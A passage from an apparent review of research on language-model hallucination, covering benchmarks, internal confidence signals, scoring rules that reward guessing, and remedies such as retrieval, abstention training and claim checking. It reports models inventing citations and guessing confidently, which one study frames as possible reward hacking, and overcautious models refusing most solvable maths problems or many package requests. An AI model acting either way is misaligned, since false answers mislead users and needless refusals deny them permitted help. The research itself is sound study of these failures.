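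The test doesn't measure how often each fact appears in text, so it can't confirm that models err more on rare facts. It does rule out one pessimistic reading of the 2023 studies, that models wouldn't get specialised facts right until they became impracticably large. Models may have improved because developers used more text, built larger networks, or trained them to recall more of what they had stored, but the test can't separate these effects.

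### Long conversations with citations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on long answers over several rounds of conversation, which give them more chances to make an error than a short question does. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Except in programming, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, and an automatic judge finds and reads the source.

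The judge counts a claim as a hallucination if the source is wrong or doesn't support the details. A true statement with a mistaken citation therefore counts as a hallucination, so the rates don't measure the share of statements that are false. Averaged over the four fields, the rate without web search was 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on. With search, the rate for Opus 4.5 was still 30%. These models date from late 2025, and developers have since replaced them. The averages also mix two measures, because in programming a single invented package or function made the whole response count as a failure.

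More capable models did better. In the GPT-5 family, the error rate fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5. Reasoning also helped the GPT models, but asking them to reason more didn't reliably help further. Models that reasoned longer also wrote more detailed answers, which gave them more chances to make errors.

The kinds of error on the research questions suggest that how often a fact appears in text may matter. Without search, Opus 4.5 cited a wrong or non-existent source for 39% of its claims, but for 84% the source did not support the content. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 28% and 74%. Fan and colleagues suggest that content errors are more common because a paper's title recurs on many web pages, while its detailed findings often appear only in the paper. A model may then learn that the paper exists and roughly what it is about, and fill in the rest with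 what such papers usually contain. Fan and colleagues didn't count the occurrences, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. In a scored sample of ten responses, the judge agreed with human readers on 97% of sources but only 88% of content, where the two readers agreed with each other on 92.5%.

In the fields where models had to cite sources, the rate rose in later rounds. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, as we would expect if the model treats its earlier mistakes as part of the context. In programming, the rate fell. Those conversations tended to narrow from a broad request, such as building an application, to a specific one, such as fixing a single function, which left the model less to invent.

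Fan and colleagues then ran a smaller test that was more directly about rarity. They asked 350 short questions, some about real but obscure things and others about invented ones. For artworks and research papers, they used the same wording for both kinds. The real artworks came from local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to decline when the item was invented and more likely to answer wrongly when it was real.

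So errors don't simply increase as facts get rarer. Models often detect that a nonexistent paper is unfamiliar, because the training text never mentions it. An obscure real paper is mentioned a little, which is enough for the model to treat a question about it as answerable but often not enough to answer it. Fan and colleagues call this a dangerous middle zone. Their explanation fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that partial learning can come with overconfidence, although in that experiment the network was also overconfident about people who never appeared in its training text.

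### Findings that no longer hold

Much of the evidence about models' errors comes from models that are no longer in use. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they repeated the original test, fitted a trend line to the results by release date and used it to estimate the size of the effect at the end of September 2026. They divided this estimate by the size of the effect in the original study, so 1 means that the effect is unchanged and 0 means that it has gone. They classified a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect was left.

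| Verdict | Number of findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | invented citations, miscounted letters |
| Weakened | 17 | the reversal curse, errors in niche fields, social biases, invented software packages |
| Persists | 8 | mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 | models' preference for their own output when they act as judges |

The best-known failures are among those that have declined most. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on Queen and Zou's study, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the leading models invent citations at a rate at or close to zero. Errors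 in counting letters, such as the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", have also become less common.

The findings that have weakened are more closely related to rare facts. Newer models still show the reversal curse and make errors about niche subjects, as one would expect if learning from text remains uneven but models have become better at compensating for it. Social biases have also shrunk without disappearing. However, a smaller bias on a particular test doesn't necessarily mean that a model is closer to real frequencies. OLMo 3's shift towards female characters took it further from the gender balance of the American workforce.

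A verdict describes a trend across models, so an expired effect can still be strong in some of them. An expired effect also isn't always rare in absolute terms. If the error rate is the measure of the effect, a rate of 55% would count as expired once it fell to 11%. The newest models invent citations at a rate well below that.

This decline makes it harder to argue that invented references are an inevitable result of learning from text, and Kalai and Vempala's theorem never implied that they were. The cause is unclear, because the number of fake citations would fall whether newer models remember more publications or have become more willing to leave out references they are unsure of.

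## Why does a model guess when it could say that it does not know?

A model that invents a citation could have left it out. To do that reliably, it needs an internal sign that it doesn't know the answer, and training that teaches it to decline when that sign is present. The evidence for such signs is stronger than one might expect for a program that only predicts words.

### Signals that separate known answers from guesses

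Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested early Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. In one experiment, they had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. When the largest model gave "true" a probability above 50%, its answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts side by side improved its judgement on short questions.

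They also trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

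| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model could therefore learn to recognise what it knew, but a model that had learned this for trivia predicted its own successes little better than chance on some other tasks. Such predictions might also reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes only slightly better than the other's.

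Repeated sampling gives a signal without extra training. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. If a share pᵢ of the answers has meaning i, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Different wordings of one answer count as the same meaning, so a model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so the entropy is log 3, or 1.10. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect wrong and arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. When a fact is overshadowed, a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and the entropy is then 0, just as it would be if the answer were right.

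Other signals are just as specific to one kind of error. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, as it processed true and false statements. The classifier separated new true and false statements well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but scored 0.43 on real and invented citations, no better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels. A classifier trained on citations scored 0.89 on citations from other questions, so the model's activity did contain information about which citations were fake, but the general classifier didn't detect it. Naboulsi adds that this shows only that someone can read the difference from the model's activity, not that the model "knows" a citation is fake.

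### Mistaking a familiar name for a known fact

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one such signal controls whether a model answers. The researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, by tracing features, patterns of internal activity that they could link to a concept. They found that declining is the default:

1. A question from a user activates "can't answer" features, which push the model towards saying that it lacks the information.
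2. A well-known name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

The made-up name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger the second step, so the model declines to name his sport. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. Post-training also affects whether the model guesses. The model answered "Pickleball" when it was given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" instead of a question.

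The switch can fail because it responds to familiarity, and a familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name had partly activated the "known answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined instead. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about a less well-known researcher.

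This could explain why the models that Fan and colleagues tested gave more wrong answers about obscure real papers than about invented ones. But the tracing covers only a few prompts in one model, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

### Right answers that the model doesn't give

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer although its internal activity contains evidence for the right one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) gave 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. When a model got the first token of an answer wrong, Ruscio and Thompson looked for the right token in its middle layers. They counted the answer as readable if that token scored higher there than the first tokens of up to eight answers to similar questions, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

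Three methods of reading the layers found the right answer in 23 to 43% of the failures, depending on the method and the model. Some of these are coincidences, since any one of nine candidates would come first 11% of the time by chance. A control trained on random labels flagged 10 to 15% of failures, while the properly trained version flagged 27 to 31%. All three methods agreed on only 10 to 16% of failures, so the model already had the right answer in only a minority of its errors.

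The token with the highest final score wins. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the internal support for the right token to the level typical of the model's correct answers, that token won in 83 to 92% of failures. The complete answer was right in only 30 to 38%, because the model often followed the right first token with the wrong ending. The edit requires knowing the answer beforehand, so it explains errors but can't correct them when the model is in use.

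Researchers also found questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, such as with a different instruction line. Copying internal activity from the successful attempt into the failed one produced the right first token in 56 to 89% of cases, compared with 0 to 12% when the activity came from a different question. For these questions, "I don't know" would be better than a false answer, but the model could have given the correct one.

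### Why guessing scores better

Internal signals help only if training gives the model a reason to use them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models give it a reason to ignore them. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Some guess always has a chance of being right, so guessing scores more on average than abstaining. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays would score about 2.7 points on average and make about 997 false statements. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, random guessing would score about 250 points.

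The rule also discourages answers that are true but vague. "Sometime in autumn" is correct for Adam Kalai's birthday, but it earns no credit on a test that requires the date.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, taken mainly from two public leaderboards, and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong. These include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which ask exam questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. The exception, WildBench, uses another model to rate answers from 1 to 10. The rating model is told to give 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user meaningfully, but 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations, so WildBench may also reward guessing.

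*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) identifies two ways in which benchmark scores can affect models. Developers may use the scores to choose which version to release, and they may use the same questions to set rewards in reinforcement learning. A common method, GRPO, compares several responses to a question and favours those that score above their average. Suppose that a model responds eight times to a question, with four abstentions and four guesses, one of them right. Only the right guess earns a point, so the average score is 1/8. The right guess is 7/8 above the average, while each wrong guess and each abstention is 1/8 below it and receives the same penalty. In total, training pushes guesses up by 7/8 − 3/8 = 1/2 and abstentions down by 1/2.

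### Calibration after post-training

Rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right also encourage overconfidence. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these probabilities are accurate. Sampling in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while always choosing the first answer is right 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%, even though the evidence for it hasn't changed.

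This may be why GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before. But OpenAI's charts don't show which part of the training caused the change, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

Models trained with human feedback may retain information about how likely their answers are to be correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that such models appeared badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three different tests. At that temperature, probabilities of 90% and 10% for two answers become 71% and 29%. The higher temperature shrinks the differences between probabilities without changing the order of the answers, so training had mostly exaggerated those differences. Related work found a similar pattern in gender bias, where a model trained with human feedback had about the same bias score as a base model at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues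 warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that changing the temperature can't undo.

### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions of existing tests. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence p can then expect

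p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the target. For t = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper gives the second as 2, a misprint. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from a confidence of 67%.)

| Confidence in the answer | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
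|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. The proposal is new in stating the target in each question's instructions and in applying it to the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests. Stating the target lets a model adjust, and lets testers check whether it declines to answer more often as the target rises. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no model is best for every penalty. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the use and the user.

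Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks, already has models state their confidence and reports the calibration error. This doesn't replace a penalty for wrong answers, because a model that gets every answer wrong has no calibration error if it states a confidence of 0% each time.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much an accuracy score can hide. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report these results:

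| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The points in the last two rows are calculated from the percentages. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini. It attempted 51 more questions per hundred and got 2 more right and 49 more wrong. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. A model that declined every question would score 0, which is better than the negative scores here. Those scores don't show how well either model would follow a stated target, because neither had been told of a penalty.

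### An experiment with fake citations

The scoring argument shows that models are rewarded for guessing, but not how many errors this causes. A model may invent a citation because it can't recall a real one, because training has favoured answers with citations, or both. Naboulsi tried to separate these causes and registered the predictions and methods before querying any model.

The study used 900 questions about American case law, scientific literature and medicine, divided equally among three kinds:

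- Some asked for well-known works that a capable model should be able to cite.
- Some asked for real but rarely cited works that a model had probably not memorised.
- Some asked for works that didn't exist.

If models invented citations only because they lacked knowledge, they should behave similarly on the obscure and nonexistent works. But if training had taught them to produce citations for their own sake, Naboulsi expected inventions to increase most for the obscure works, where the incentive to fake one is strongest.

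Twelve versions of open models, covering four stages from base model to finished assistant, answered every question. For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in finished assistants. But it rose about as steeply for well-known works, so the specific prediction failed. The test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more models raised that chance to 83%, but the predicted pattern still didn't appear.

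Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. A request for at least two citations raised the share of answers with invented citations from 34% to 74% in post-trained models, but lowered it from 9% to 1% in base models. Longer answers have more room for citations, so the models were also asked for a long answer with no mention of sources. The share in post-trained models was 28 percentage points lower with that prompt than with the request for citations. The fall in base models is less reliable. One base model added later, Qwen2.5-72B, invented more citations when asked for them, and the others often gave none. Only 5% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained a citation, compared with 76% from its post-trained version.

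Naboulsi tested whether a carelessly designed reward could favour such answers by training a simple judge on surface features of citations, without checking whether the works existed. The judge scored the finished model's answer above the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance, so the judge had rewarded the number of citations rather than how scholarly they looked.

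These results are compatible with the incentive account but don't establish it. A model trained to follow instructions may supply two citations because the user asked for two, even if training never rewarded invented ones. Most of the increase in invented citations also came in the first stage of post-training, in which models imitate example answers. The odds of an invented citation were 10 times the base model's after that stage and 17 times after preference training, with no further rise in the last stage. Imitating well-referenced answers without knowing the references could produce much of the effect before any training that rewards right answers. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards to settle the question.

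The rates are uncertain. An automatic judge classified most of the citations, and it detected 78% of the fakes in a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, though no second person checked those labels. The models were also small or medium-sized open ones, whereas Queen and Zou found that the newest models rarely invent citations.

### Objections to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better benchmarks can't fix hallucination because a model has no mechanism for detecting when it lacks a factual basis. On this view, a model produces "I don't know" as it does any other string of words, when the context resembles examples in its training data, so rewarding that answer would not teach the model when to use it.

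The claim that no such mechanism exists is too strong. The models of Kadavath and colleagues learned to predict their own errors on new trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.86, and researchers at Anthropic could switch a model between answering and declining by changing its "known answer" features. Abstention is useful even as a learned pattern if it occurs mostly when the model would be wrong. The evidence better supports a weaker objection, that the signals often fail on new kinds of questions and that a familiar name can lead a model to answer when it doesn't know the answer. A penalty would make a model act on its signals, but it can't correct them when they are inaccurate.

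Models also abstain too rarely even before anyone scores their answers. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", their largest base model, which no reinforcement learning had taught to guess, chose it too rarely, even with 20 worked examples in the prompt. This is consistent with the account of Kalai and colleagues, who attribute base models' errors to fitting the training text and use scoring only to explain why later training hasn't removed them.

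Models also began to decline more questions while the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half of the SimpleQA questions, although this lowered its accuracy score. Developers evidently respond to other pressures, such as complaints from users and their own guidelines. Under OpenAI's rules for its models, for example, admitting uncertainty is better than making a confident statement that may be wrong. Scoring can therefore slow progress without preventing it. Giving a model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

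### Have benchmarks adopted the proposal?

In September 2026, a year after the proposal, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found that the best-known older tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) still gave no credit for abstaining. These tests date from 2019 to 2021, so their rules are weak evidence of how newer benchmarks score abstaining.

Some newer tests penalise errors. The AA-Omniscience index, for example, deducts one point for a wrong answer, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. But it is a separate test of knowledge and hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues argued that such tests would have little effect while the main tests rewarded guessing.

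Changing an existing benchmark takes little technical work. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) adapted GSM8K and two sets of multiple-choice questions by adding an "I don't know" option and stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. In its GSM8K example, the penalty is 100 points, so a model should answer a school mathematics problem only if it is more than 99% sure.

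## Which remedies reduce these errors, and what do they cost?

New scoring rules would give developers a reason to reduce errors, but not a method. Developers can put evidence into the prompt, train a model to decline to answer, or check the text after the model writes it. To reduce bias, they can also change the training text or how the program chooses words. (Upweighting and CoDA also act at these two steps, but they are meant to reduce false statements.) Each method has drawbacks, which may include more computing time, fewer correct answers because the model declines more often, or a poorer match with real frequencies.

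### Supplying evidence

Retrieval means finding relevant documents and adding them to the context before the model answers. In a common version, a program splits a collection of documents into passages and computes a vector for each, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. It then computes a vector for the user's question and copies the passages with the nearest vectors into the prompt. With web search, the model writes search queries and reads the pages they return.

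A document in the prompt can supply a fact that the model would otherwise have to guess. A birthday that appears in only one obituary is hard for a network to learn, but if the obituary is in the prompt, the model only has to copy the date. Retrieval also helps with people who don't appear in the training text, as long as the collection being searched includes them.

Giving a model retrieved passages can make its answers much more accurate. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, about American rivers. It answered 50.1% of the questions correctly from memory and 89.5% with five retrieved passages. Ackermann and Emanuilov ran each test once, on different numbers of questions, so the size of the gain is approximate.

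OpenAI tested its 2025 models on FActScore, which breaks biographies into short claims. Without web browsing, 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false, compared with 24.2% of the older o3's. With browsing, the figures fell to 1.0% and 5.7%. OpenAI found more errors in real ChatGPT conversations, where 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong even with browsing.

Search helped less reliably with the long, cited answers that Fan and colleagues tested. The table gives the error rates for these answers, measured by unsupported claims in the first three fields and by faulty responses in programming.

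| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2, reasoning on | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

In two of the eight comparisons, the error rate was slightly higher with search.

Some errors remain because the search doesn't find the answer. The model may then guess anyway, and the retrieved text can even encourage it to. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave retrieved documents to Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions. Its right answers rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because it declined to answer less often. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, wrong answers rose from 64.7% to 73.0%. Perhaps a passage about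 the right subject makes a question seem answerable, as a familiar name does, even if the passage lacks the answer. Qwen2.5 7B benefited more, with wrong answers falling from 61.4% to 46.5%.

In other cases the model finds the right document but misrepresents it. On the research questions, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a wrong or non-existent source from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims had content that the source didn't support. For GPT-5.2, the figures with search were 6.4% and 51.6%. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they retrieved, so a model could identify a paper without being able to read it. Giving a model the text doesn't completely solve the problem. On the grounding test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which requires a model to base its answer on a document it has been given, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, GPT-5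 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

A model can also answer from a frequent association in its training data instead of from the document it is given. In the NQ-Swap test, which replaces a name in the passage with a different one, Llama 2 7B rarely gave the substituted name. A model that answers this way would also fail to use a document that corrects what it learned in training.

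Retrieval adds search time and computation, since the model has to process every retrieved passage. It also shifts the assumption of error-free text from the training corpus to the retrieved documents. If a retrieved page has the wrong date, a model that copies it will give the wrong date too.

### Training a model to decline

When the evidence is missing, the model needs to decline. Wei and colleagues trained models to do so with TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which treats declining as an error.

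Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 36.7% right and 63.3% wrong answers after training with the right-or-wrong reward, and 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong after training with TruthRL. Per 100 questions, TruthRL training therefore led to 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer wrong ones, a loss of 0.13 right answers for each wrong answer avoided. Compared with the model before either kind of training, it led to 1.1 fewer right answers and 32.6 fewer wrong ones.

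The price of caution depends on how good the withheld answers would have been. If a share a of them would have been right, each avoided error costs

a / (1 − a)

right answers. Withholding guesses that are right 10% of the time costs 0.11 right answers per error. At 50% the price is 1, and at 80% it is 4. The price therefore rises as a model becomes more cautious, because it has already withheld its worst guesses.

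Wei and colleagues showed this rise by testing different rewards for declining. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents and changed only that reward. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one −1, so answering with confidence p has an expected reward of 2p − 1. The model should therefore answer when its confidence is above 25% if declining earns −0.5, 50% if it earns 0, and 75% if it earns 0.5.

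| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 0.15 right answers for each error avoided, and raising it from 0 to 0.5 removed 1.7. A medical service might accept the larger loss of right answers, but a quiz application would not.

If the reward fixed a model's level of caution, developers would have to train a separate model for each level. Kalai and colleagues' proposal avoids this by stating a confidence target in the prompt, but an early attempt to train a model on many targets failed, and the model declined to answer equally often whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in GRPO, the training method that compares several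 responses to the same question.

If a model abstains four times and answers wrongly four times, a penalty of 1 makes the average reward −0.5, so each abstention is 0.5 above the average and each error is 0.5 below. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a target of 90%, the differences are 4.5. Standard GRPO divides these differences by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so both sets become +1 and −1 and the effect of the larger penalty disappears. Most groups of responses contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the model received little information about the target.

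He and colleagues removed the division. To keep the large penalties from destabilizing training, they also multiplied all rewards for a target t by (1 − t)ᵇ and raised b gradually from 0 to 1. At b = 1 and a target of 90%, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. With these smaller values, the model should still answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

Averaged over eight tests of mathematics, science and factual knowledge, a Qwen3 model with four billion weights then declined about 19% of questions when the target was 10% and 49% when it was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. By a rough calculation from these averages, the model lost 14 right answers and avoided 16 wrong ones per 100 questions, or about 0.85 right answers lost per error avoided. When the target was 0 and it had to answer every question,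 it got 57.4% right, close to the 58.2% of a model trained only for accuracy.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Instead of declining, a model can answer and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 60% earns 0.36 on average, and one that states 100% earns only 0.20. In general, the best q equals the true probability p and earns p², so the model also does best by choosing its most probable answer.

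Other penalties for misplaced confidence can encourage wrong answers. If the penalty uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome instead of the squared term, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% scores 0, so the model would score higher by giving a wrong answer.

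Damani and colleagues tested their reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require two paragraphs of evidence, after removing one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. Training with this reward instead of for accuracy alone reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3. Accuracy hardly changed (63.0% against 62.1%), but the model wrote 249 tokens per answer instead of 92 because it also analysed its uncertainty. Without this analysis, it wrote 113 tokens per answer and the gap was 9 points.

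On six other sets of questions, the gap was 46 points after ordinary training and 21 after the new training. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to two answers that couldn't both be right. So a user who treats a stated 90% as exact can still be misled, especially on unfamiliar kinds of question. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

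### When declining goes wrong

Teaching a model to say "I don't know" can make it say so too often. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples that gave this answer to questions the model had failed in 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training questions, the model then declined to answer 91.3% of the time, and the share it solved fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The examples had evidently taught it to abstain by default instead of judging when to abstain. TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning, avoided this problem and solved 84.6%. However, *KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning methods of this kind still cause excessive refusals and some loss of accuracy.

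Frequent refusals can make a model look more reliable than its answers are. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invent software packages, a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name. Of the packages that GPT-5.4-mini mentioned, 5.02% didn't exist, the highest rate of the five. But only 2.15% of its responses contained an invented package, the lowest rate, mainly because it refused 31.51% of the requests.

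Training a model to decline also works poorly when it can answer few of the questions correctly. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, the larger model used by He and colleagues, with 30 billion weights, could answer only about 8% of the questions correctly. After their training, the accuracy of the answers it gave still fell short of the requested level by 37 points on average, the same as after ordinary training. It declined more often, but most of the answers it gave were still wrong.

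Search agents, which are models that run their own searches, also have to learn when to stop. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) argues that rewarding only right answers can't teach an agent to decline when its searches fail. The paper sets the basic reward for declining at 1 − p, where p is the agent's estimated chance of success on that question. Attempting an answer earns p on average, so it earns more than declining only when p is above 50%.

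### Checking after writing

A program can decide when to decline a question by getting several answers to it from the model and measuring how much they disagree, using semantic entropy. If most of the answers agree, it can return the most common one.

Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one, and they help only with errors that vary from sample to sample, because voting favors whichever answer the model already gives most often. Suppose there are two possible answers and the program takes the majority of nine samples. If the model is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 27% of the time, but if the model is wrong 80% of the time, as it may be about an overshadowed fact, the majority is wrong 98% of the time.

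Training can make voting even less effective. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, voting over more samples from the original Llama model increased both correct answers and abstentions and reduced errors. After training for accuracy alone, the model almost never abstained, and voting reduced its errors much less.

Checking each claim against outside sources can catch errors that the model repeats every time. Fan and colleagues built such a checker to grade their tests, and developers could use the same steps to filter answers:

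1. A model extracts individual claims and their cited sources from the text.
2. It searches the web for evidence, for up to five rounds per claim, and stops once it has enough.
3. The program downloads web pages and PDFs and selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant passages.
4. A model decides whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim.

The search fees for ten responses, with about 120 claims, came to $0.11, not counting the cost of the judging model. The whole process cost about a third as much as having an OpenAI model do the search itself. Two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check the same responses. An older checker, SAFE, reads only the short extracts on a search results page, so it can reject a true claim whose evidence is outside those extracts. SAFE agreed with the human readers on 81.8% of the content judgements, compared with 87.9% for the new checker.

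Even a checker that accurate can remove more true claims than false ones. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false, and the checker correctly judges 88% of the true claims and 88% of the false ones. It would remove about 9 false claims and 11 true ones, or about 1.2 true claims for each false one. About 1 of the remaining 80 claims would be false.

Asking the model to review its own answer takes fewer resources. GPT-4 identified most of its false justifications when given them separately, but a wrong association in a model's weights can cause errors in both the answer and the review.

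For a narrow subject, a program can check a model's claims against a database instead of the web. Ackermann and Emanuilov describe a "licensing oracle" that turns each claim into a subject, a relation and an object, such as a river, "flows through" and a state, and blocks the claim if the database doesn't support it. They report 89.1% accuracy on rivers and no false answers to questions that the database couldn't answer. But their test assumed that the program extracted every claim perfectly, and they had used a language model to fill in about 15% of the database's attributes. The oracle also blocks true claims that are missing from the database, so it suits narrow subjects better than open conversation.

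Developers can also check answers during training, so that users don't have to wait for the check. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the training rewards an answer only if retrieved sources support everything in it. The training also penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour, which helps preserve the correct answers it already gave.

### Reducing bias in the training text

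A claim checker would approve a set of accurate biographies that covered every male engineer in a country and none of the women, because each sentence would be true. Reducing this kind of bias requires changing how often each group appears in the training text rather than removing false sentences.

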